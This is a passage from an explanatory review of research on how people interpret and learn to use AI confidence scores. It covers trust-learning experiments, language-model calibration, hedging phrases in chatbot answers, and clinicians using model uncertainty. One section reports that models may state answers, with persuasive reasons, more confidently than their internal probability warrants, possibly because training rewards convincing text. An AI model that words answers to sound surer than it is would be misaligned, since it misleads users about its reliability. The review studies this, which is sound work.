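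With the overconfident AI, participants changed their baseline trust faster after its mistakes (fitted learning rate 0.46) than after its successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they changed it faster after successes (0.51) than after mistakes (0.14). Li and Steyvers take this to mean that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal an AI's bias. By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one.

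With *b* = −1.9 and *w* near 2.8, a participant thinks the overconfident AI is probably right only when its confidence exceeds about 66%. This cutoff was about 30% at the starting values, and the best cutoff was 75%, so the average participant had corrected most of the bias in 50 trials.

The mathematical model matched 75% of participants' individual judgements, but Li and Steyvers report no comparison with rival explanations. They also inferred perceived accuracy from how often people answered "correct", without asking how likely they thought the AI was to be right. Someone who believes the AI has a 70% chance of being right, and therefore always answers "correct", would look certain. Some of the rise in *w* may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than more extreme beliefs.

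### When high confidence means a wrong answer

Participants had much more trouble with the reversed AI. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. By this standard, 44% of people with the reversed AI did not learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Those who did learn ended with an average *w* of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a sign of error. The non-learners ended with an average of 0.01. Both groups had started with positive values, so on average the non-learners had stopped using the score without learning to reverse it. Their average could also include some people who still took high confidence as a good sign and others who were beginning to take it as a bad one.

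The learners' sensitivity changed about 30 times as fast as the non-learners' after the AI's mistakes, and about three times as fast after its successes. This hardly explains why the groups differed, because Li and Steyvers had sorted people by whether their judgements improved. A cutoff based on 20 trials is also imprecise, since someone who guessed every time would have about a 13% chance of counting as a learner.

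A working model's confidence is unlikely to be completely reversed, but it can be reversed for particular kinds of case. For the invented patients with old scars, for example, a higher score meant a lower chance of illness if the doctor was doubtful. A doctor would have to learn that the score is backwards only for some patients, which is probably harder than learning that it is always backwards.

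### When the answers seldom arrive

Li and Steyvers made their task easier to learn than most real tasks. Participants saw the correct answer within seconds, and the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge would have been correct 97% of the time. As a result, even the standard version was not calibrated in the usual sense, since its answers at 70% confidence were almost always right.

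Real scores can be much less informative. Poelitz and colleagues measured how well the uncertainty of three vision-language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) separated their right and wrong moves in a puzzle, and found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.66. Suppose an AI is right half the time and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.65, a user who made the best possible use of the scores would judge about 61% of the answers correctly. Over 50 trials, she would make about 30 correct judgements, compared with 25 by guessing, and chance could easily hide that difference.

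Participants also had no evidence of their own about the dots. Li and Steyvers note that real users can often check an answer independently. A doctor who examines a scan herself may catch the model's mistake without feedback, but she also has to learn when her judgement is better than the model's, which this experiment did not test.

Even when a confidence score is informative, users learn more slowly if they often don't find out whether the model was right. Suppose a model's outputs at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time. An analyst would need the outcomes of about 85 such outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Users who learn the truth in one case out of ten would have to see about 850 such outputs and remember the results.

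The outcomes users see may also be a biased sample. If a model is underconfident about good loan applicants and the bank rejects everyone with a low score, the bank will never see the repayments that would reveal the error. The bank is more likely to notice an overconfident model, because it sees when applicants it accepted default. Users can therefore learn from experience to correct for a model's overconfidence while still missing its underconfidence.

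In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people have no information about a model's performance, how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident influences how much they rely on it. Agreement can be misleading. Suppose a person and a model are each right in 80% of these cases, and each case has two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the person would always agree with them, so it would look much more reliable, although it is no more accurate and can never correct them.

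Explaining the published figures better may not be enough to improve how people use a system. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies can make stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people rely on the system or how well they and the system perform together.

Practice on old cases with known answers is a more direct substitute for missing feedback. Li and Steyvers' participants typically finished the experiment in about nine minutes, so a hospital could find time to give new users a similar session with past scans. The cases would have to resemble current ones and include enough of the model's mistakes at high and low confidence. Li and Steyvers did not test whether people remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere.

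Corrective feedback can also repeatedly fail to change what people say they believe about an AI, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). Possible reasons include that early results have a lasting influence and that people tire of answering the same question many times. The paper suggests testing running summaries of performance and prompts that ask people to reflect on the evidence. A running summary that counted right answers separately at each confidence level would give users the information that the single total in the speed-dating experiments left out.

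## Chatbots and language models that say how sure they are

Li and Steyvers' participants could learn what a confidence score meant because they saw one with every answer. Users of language-model chatbots such as ChatGPT usually see no score. They read a fluent answer and judge from its wording how likely it is to be right, which they do poorly in experiments. A developer can add phrases such as "I'm not sure", but these help only if they appear mainly in wrong answers.

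### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Unlike the course chatbot, which chose among answers that researchers had written in advance, a language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token.

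These token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to 1. If they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the total is 0.80, so the model's confidence in A is 0.40/0.80 = 50%.

Longer answers are harder to score because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. A model might divide its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital", although they mean the same thing. One way to avoid this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

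A developer can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question many times. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so their answers vary. If seven answers out of ten give the year 1912, the agreement is 70%. Some methods group the answers by meaning first, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Asking repeatedly works without access to token probabilities, but it takes more computing. It also measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a false date may give it every time and show full agreement.

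The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found these percentages less accurate than token probabilities. Poelitz and colleagues cite research that found them better calibrated, for models that developers had trained on people's ratings of answers.

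A chatbot's wording may not reflect the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model can give an answer a probability of 46% and still write "The answer is C", followed by a paragraph of reasons. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes, though neither has firm evidence behind it yet. People who compare answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so models may learn to write convincingly whether or not they are right. And once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

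### How well recent models' confidence matches their accuracy

Poelitz and colleagues compared different sources of confidence on the same decisions. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and the model picks one of 24. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece on 53% of 554 turns. The table compares GPT-4.1's raw token probabilities, those probabilities after a correction for overconfidence, and the model's estimate when asked how likely each piece was to be the right one.

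| Source of confidence | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 97% | 44 points | 0.64 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 53% | 16 points | 0.62 |
| Asking the model | 55% | 15 points | 0.65 |

The raw probabilities were badly overconfident, and the correction removed nearly all of the overconfidence. But the three sources did not differ significantly in how well they separated right picks from wrong ones, and none did it well. Poelitz and colleagues could not get token probabilities for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so they had to prompt those models to state their confidence.

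When asked, all three models expressed more uncertainty if the person's description was vague. They hardly did so when the puzzle contained several similar pieces, although errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often moved most of their confidence to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A low confidence score could therefore warn a user about a vague request, but not about a mix-up between two pieces that fit the same description.

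The models also seldom told their partner about their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Even in that range, withholding doubtful answers to remove errors also removes many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%, which leaves it answering fewer than 40 out of 100 questions.

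That example fits an AUC near the top of the range. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the model would have to withhold half of its right answers at an AUC of about 0.84, and about 85% of them at 0.75. The same paper reports that most leading models rarely decline to answer, and this loss of right answers may be one reason.

Calibration depends on the task and on how the developer obtains the confidence estimate, so these results do not give a single figure for language models in general. The newest model in the puzzle tests was GPT-5.5, and later ones may do better.

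### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a language model's answers convey its confidence to readers. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence.

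GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers measured internal confidence using the letter probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and the true-or-false method for the trivia. In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style.

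| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two much better, but that information was lost when the models put their answers into words.

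Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers included many doubtful answers to cover all levels of confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions. A reader used to a more accurate chatbot could not have known this. The low AUCs are harder to explain by the choice of questions, because they do not depend on how high readers' estimates were overall.

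In the second experiment, 179 other participants read responses that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation.

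The longer explanations didn't help readers judge whether an answer was right. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge. A developer who adds reasons to make a chatbot more transparent could therefore make people more confident in its wrong answers too.

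Readers were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". The researchers had varied these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so the phrases often misled readers, much like the labels in the puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-chosen wording by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on its phrases more than these participants, who saw "I am sure" on many doubtful answers.

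In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's answer. Although their estimates improved, matched wording did not make their own answers more accurate. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' income study, they could better recognise doubtful answers but lacked the knowledge to correct them.

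### Putting doubt into words

Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it came after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". After a plain "I would answer it's", the figure was 68%. All the percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 judgements per phrase, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

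Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether phrases like the title of their paper, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, change people's decisions. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with its answers. The expressions also made participants' own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because participants followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Poelitz and colleagues, however, describe the same experiment as showing no improvement in accuracy.

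Impersonal expressions such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person wording works better, since an effect that just reaches significance may hardly differ from one that just misses it. If the difference is real, it may be because readers take "I'm not sure" as a comment on the particular answer and "it's not clear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge.

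### A hedge on every answer, or mainly on the wrong ones

A chatbot's hedge can lower a user's reliance on it in two different ways. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. She replaces the answers she rejects with her own, which are right half the time.

In a hypothetical example, a developer adds "I'm not sure" to every chatbot answer, and the user then accepts only 60% of them. If the developer instead adds it mainly to wrong answers, the user accepts 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

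| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Wrong share of accepted answers | Correct in the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 72 | 18 | 20% | 77 |
| Hedge on every answer | 48 | 12 | 20% | 68 |
| Hedge mainly on wrong answers | 68 | 6 | 8% | 81 |

A hedge on every answer leads the user to reject 6 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. The answers she still accepts are no more reliable than before, and she ends up worse off than with no hedge. A hedge on only selected answers leads her to reject 12 wrong answers and 4 right ones.

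In general, if a hedge makes her reject *n* more answers, a share *r* of these were right, and she is right on a share *q* of them herself, the number of correct answers changes by

$$n\,(q - r)$$

Hedging every answer changes the expected number of correct answers by 30 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −9, while hedging only the answers more likely to be wrong changes it by 16 × (0.50 − 0.25) = +4. Hedging every answer helps only people who are right more often than the chatbot. Results such as Kim and colleagues' therefore depend on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much the participants know, and a phrase that improves accuracy on difficult questions could reduce it on easy ones.

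Poelitz and colleagues tested both well-targeted and poorly targeted statements of confidence with 210 people. Each participant read one of five versions of recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and decided whether to accept the AI's move.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
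| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped, even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. Hedging all the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped more and worked about as well as letting participants see the board, but the researchers had to know which moves were wrong.

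A real system has to base its hedges on its own uncertainty, and these hedges often appeared on right moves. People accepted 49% of the right moves that came with a hedge, while people who saw the same moves without one accepted 87%. If the rates in the table held for 100 answers, 80 of them right, adding these hedges to the descriptions would make people reject about 15 more right answers and only one or two more wrong ones.

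That estimate is rough, because adding these hedges to the description made no statistically significant difference and only 36% of the moves in the experiment were right. The test also put the realistic hedge at an unusual disadvantage. On the turns the researchers chose, the AI's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.5, which means it contained no information about which moves were wrong, compared with 0.65 over all turns. A model with good discrimination would perform between the realistic hedge and the perfect one.

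### Notes on sources, confidence and limitations

A developer can also add notes to an answer without changing it. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, tested three kinds of note on answers from a simulated search assistant. One linked to the source passage, one gave the system's confidence as a percentage or as signal bars like those on a phone, and one warned of limitations such as a one-sided source.

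Researchers recruited 160 crowd workers, 16 for each of ten conditions. Each worker read answers to ten questions, such as how the United States reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers wrote a good and a flawed version of each answer. The flawed versions contained factual errors, were one-sided or covered only part of the subject. Notes accompanying the answers were accurate, misleading or absent. Misleading notes cited a passage that did not support the answer, gave a reversed confidence score or warned of an irrelevant problem.

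Workers rated each answer from 1 to 4 on 12 criteria, including usefulness, correctness and fairness. Answer quality significantly affected only the correctness ratings. Workers did not rate one-sided answers as significantly less fair, or incomplete answers as significantly less complete.

Workers gave lower usefulness ratings when the notes were misleading than when they were accurate. They also reported being less aware of the system's confidence when the score was misleading. But they did not rate irrelevant warnings significantly differently from relevant ones, and none of them commented that a source did not support its answer. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between text and graphic notes.

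Workers found answers most useful without notes. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that good explanations increase usefulness, but they do so only compared with misleading ones. They suggest that notes take effort to read or make people more critical. Lower ratings would be a success if people became more critical of flawed answers, but good answers also received lower ratings when they came with notes.

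The experiment measured opinions rather than decisions, so the notes could have helped people avoid errors even while making the answers seem less useful. The notes also appeared together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the confidence score. The researchers rejected 113 of 273 submissions because workers failed attention checks, and real users may read the notes no more carefully than those workers did.

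*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, also found that users may like a more transparent assistant less. Its 16 participants used four versions of a search assistant. The plainest gave only the answer, and the others successively added sources, the rewritten search query, and a line on whether the answer appeared in the source documents. With more of this information, the assistant's departures from what people expected became less erratic, but people were less satisfied with it. All 16 were regular chatbot users from the researchers' own network, so the result justifies testing such features on other people but does not justify abandoning them.

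### Trivia experts choosing between two AIs

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents, which other people had built from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In one part of the game, each team gave its own answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and chose a final answer.

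The teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the agents' answers and 82% afterwards. Picking one of the two agents at random would have scored 59%, and picking a correct agent whenever there was one would have scored 78%. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues' participants, the players could add their own knowledge. The question writers made this more likely by choosing subjects that are hard for people or for AI in different ways.

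Confidence did not strongly predict whether players switched to an AI agent's answer. A researcher with trivia experience watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave. Teams cited agreement between the agents for 55% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35%, and confidence scores for only 2%. Teams that followed the confidence scores were right 52% of the time, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on few decisions.

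The players had good reason to pay little attention to the scores. When the AIs disagreed with the team, choosing by confidence was little better than chance. Each builder had also produced scores in a different way, so scores from different agents were not on the same scale. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, an agent with 93% confidence answered carbon, and one with 87% confidence correctly answered nitrogen.

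Agreement between the agents has the same weakness as agreement among repeated samples. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. Teams got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, from 27% correct early in the tournament to 75% later. They saw the agents succeed and fail as they played, so they could learn which ones to believe.

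The experimenters did not vary the confidence scores at random, so they cannot tell what effect better scores would have had. An agent with high confidence may also have written a better explanation or had an easier question. Experts largely disregarded these poor scores, but they might have used better ones.

### Checking in everyday conversations

People in experiments know they are supposed to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, along with the messages users sent next. About three-quarters of those messages replied to something that could be checked. A language model classified those replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it ("That's wrong"). Users checked or challenged 29% of the answers.

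Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for these answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If users accepted 71, checked 15 and challenged 14 of 100 answers that expressed no uncertainty, these ratios imply that they would accept about 70, check 16 and challenge 14 of 100 answers that did.

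The effect varied with the subject of the conversation. In technical help, users were somewhat more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty (ratio 1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). Perhaps users who read "this may be a driver problem" ask how to find out, while those who disagree with "this is a driver problem" object.

These are associations, and hedges may appear more often on difficult questions, which users would query anyway. Hedges could also have a larger effect outside the chat than these small ratios show. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" and looks up the answer elsewhere may never mention it to the chatbot, and Biswas and Lin would count her next message as acceptance if she carried on. They also had no record of which answers were right, so users may have done the extra checking on right and wrong answers alike.

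## Clinicians and hospital planners shown a model's uncertainty

Few of the chatbot users were experts on the questions they asked, and a wrong answer usually did them little harm. Clinicians, like the pilots with the icing detector, have knowledge from their training that complements the model's, and following bad advice can harm a patient. In experiments, clinicians treat a model's confident and unconfident outputs differently. But few experiments separate the effect of the confidence score from the effect of the advice, and there is little evidence that the score itself improves clinicians' decisions.

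### Four kinds of help with skin-cancer images

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) compared different ways of presenting a neural network's output. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed batches of 28 skin images, choosing from seven conditions such as melanoma and ordinary moles. They diagnosed each image first on their own and then with one kind of help.

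Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of the seven conditions. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the growth was malignant, or only similar images with known diagnoses. This probably reflects the task more than the value of confidence scores, because "84% malignant" does not distinguish a melanoma from another skin cancer. No group saw the network's top diagnosis without its probability, so the experiment cannot show what the probability added to the diagnosis.

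Participants seemed to use the network's probabilities. They changed their diagnosis more often when the network gave its top choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. Experts who disagreed with the network also changed their diagnosis more often if they had been unsure (54% of the time) than if they had been confident (30%). Their accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on diagnoses they had been unsure of, and hardly changed on the others.

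False confidence misled participants at every level of experience. In a follow-up with 155 people, the researchers rearranged some of the model's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the real probabilities but fell by 6.3 with the rearranged ones.

The gain might also differ in a clinic. It was largest, at 31.5 points, for a group of early skin cancers and precancerous growths that made up a seventh of each batch but only 3% of the images the researchers drew from.

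### Radiologists with and without a model's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, revised from a 2023 working paper), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each possible condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

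The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The probabilities made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

The losses are surprising because the radiologists could see that the AI was uncertain. Someone who weighed its probabilities correctly would do no worse on average after seeing them. But the experiment varied only whether the radiologists had AI help, and that help always included probabilities, so they might have done even worse with a diagnosis without probabilities.

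Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. In the paper's theoretical model, the first mistake only reduces the benefit of the AI's help, while the second can do harm.

Suppose that half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%. The AI also gives 70%, because of the same shadow. It has added nothing, so the right figure is still 70%. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies their odds:

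$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 5.4$$

Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of 84%. If the radiologist also gives the AI only half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its odds, she still reaches 78%. If she treats patients above 75%, she would then treat this one by mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The AI's confidence would then help determine which of them reads the X-ray, but radiologists would seldom see that confidence.

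Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also made little use of good advice. They switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right. They gave up their own answer in 82 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. The advice gained them a net 57 correct answers, whereas following it every time would have gained them 815 (1,384 − 569). A display that only made these dermatologists more cautious would not help much, because they were already rejecting most of the good advice.

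### Adding probabilities to breast-cancer advice

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, compared AI advice with and without confidence scores. They asked 28 clinicians in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Every clinician completed the same five stages of ten images each. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw its probability for each option from the third stage on. In the last two stages, they also saw the suspected tumour highlighted. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

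The researchers counted confidence below 90% as low. Clinicians trusted low-confidence advice less than advice without a score (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, p = .023), agreed with it less (by 0.19 points, p = .005) and took about 50% longer over it. They trusted high-confidence advice slightly more than advice without a score, but the difference was not significant (p = .17), although the researchers write in the abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

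The abstract also claims that high confidence made clinicians rely too much on the AI and so lowered their accuracy. The published p-values behind this claim look swapped. Compared with advice that had no score, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high-confidence advice (p = .020) and 8.7 points lower with low-confidence advice (p = .675). If those p-values were right, the standard error for low confidence would be about 30 times the one for high confidence. In the results for trust, the two standard errors are almost equal. Swapping the p-values makes them almost equal for accuracy too, at 3.7 points for low confidence and 3.6 for high. Clinicians were therefore probably less accurate with low-confidence advice than with advice that had no score, and about equally accurate with high-confidence advice.

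Even so, the low-confidence scores may not have lowered the clinicians' accuracy. An AI tends to be less confident about images that are hard to read, and clinicians would probably make more mistakes on those images anyway. They might also have doubted the AI's advice on a blurred image even without seeing a score. The researchers could have checked this by calculating the AI's confidence for the images shown without scores and comparing them with images of similar confidence shown with scores. The fixed order is another problem, because clinicians may have become more practised or more tired as they went on.

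### Different amounts and formats of uncertainty information

Random assignment to different displays avoids these problems. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) reports an online experiment with 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students, the latter not yet qualified. Participants were randomly assigned to receive an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount.

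Both amounts of information gave participants a more accurate idea of what the AI could do and improved their cognitive load, the mental effort the task required. These two changes statistically accounted for effects on appropriate reliance. Perceived transparency did not account for them, and the large amount of information did not increase it. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount works best. Their result suggests that asking clinicians whether a system feels transparent is a poor way to tell whether the display helps them.

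The analysis splits the effect of the information on appropriate reliance into parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through understanding} + \text{effect through mental effort}$$

A positive effect through understanding does not show that reliance improved overall, because a negative direct effect could cancel it out. The researchers also measured understanding and effort without manipulating them, as Schmitt and colleagues did with trust in the chatbot study, so neither may have caused the better reliance.

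Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, also assigned displays at random. The task was skin-cancer screening, but the 50 participants were lay people, mostly young and well educated. They judged 15 images with an AI that was right on 12. Some saw no confidence score, and others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency. Across all displays, participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help, compared with 80% for the AI.

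*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result as more appropriate reliance on the AI when confidence was shown as a frequency. But that format may have made the AI look less reliable. At 72% confidence, participants read that, out of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign and be right about 51 of them. An AI that always gives the more likely answer would call all 100 benign and be right about 72 of them. Someone who compared 51 with 100 could have trusted the AI much less than someone who saw "72%".

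An even smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), did test professionals. Five medical experts saw a model's labels for images of blood cells along with uncertainty scores, and they agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. But some of those wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who agreed with them was using the score as intended. The study also did not measure how often experts agreed with wrong labels when they saw no scores.

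### Forecasts for nurse schedules

Hospital staff also use predictions to plan shifts. Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward's patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. They tested it with 16 employees of a hospital, including 12 ward managers or assistant managers who make schedules and four nurses.

Each participant used three versions of the forecasts. One showed a single line. Another added a shaded band for the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, with a short explanation of how to read it. The third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, and participants always saw it last. They saw the other two in random order.

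After using each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. They also picked out particular days from the forecasts. The table gives their average F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of all correct days that they found. A perfect score is 1.

| Version | Confidence in decisions | Days that need action | Days with least certain absences | Days with most certain care demand |
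|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.96 | not asked | not asked |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Line, band and past results | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Participants' confidence differed between the versions (p = .011), mainly because they were less confident with the band than with the line alone (p = .006). Their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

Many participants misread the band by taking its highest or lowest point as the sign of greatest or least uncertainty, instead of looking at its width. Some still did this after reading the explanation. Others understood the band but did not know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?"

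A planner can answer this question if they know how bad it is to have too few nurses compared with too many. If being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many, the planner should schedule enough nurses to cover demand 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. Assuming that demand follows a bell curve, a forecast of ten nurses calls for about 11 if the band runs from 8 to 12, and about 12 if it runs from 5 to 15. One participant similarly would plan a buffer of extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend including such advice in the display, which would also help people who cannot read the band.

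### Is lower confidence a cost or a correction?

A drop in confidence is a correction if people were too sure of their decisions before. AI help can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with an AI's help (p = .018), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the AI was made up, yet the average confidence rating of physicians and medical students diagnosing ear infections rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale.

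Clinicians' confidence may also not drop when the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. The developers plan to show how certain the model is. This would help if it made clinicians less sure of the diagnoses the AI got wrong.

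The planners' drop in confidence looks more like a drawback. Those who misread the band did not understand how uncertain the forecasts were, so any confidence they lost was probably due to confusion. The planners' confidence was also unrelated to how well they answered the questions about the forecasts, and the band did not significantly change those answers.

But the study cannot show whether participants' lower confidence was a correction or a sign of confusion. The questions had fixed answers, whereas staffing a ward weeks ahead is uncertain, so some doubt about it is reasonable. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the bands did not measure the model's real uncertainty. Participants rated their confidence once for each version rather than for each day, so the researchers could not check whether it fell only on days with wide bands. A correction should produce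 that pattern, while confusion would probably lower confidence on all days.

### Workload and responsibility

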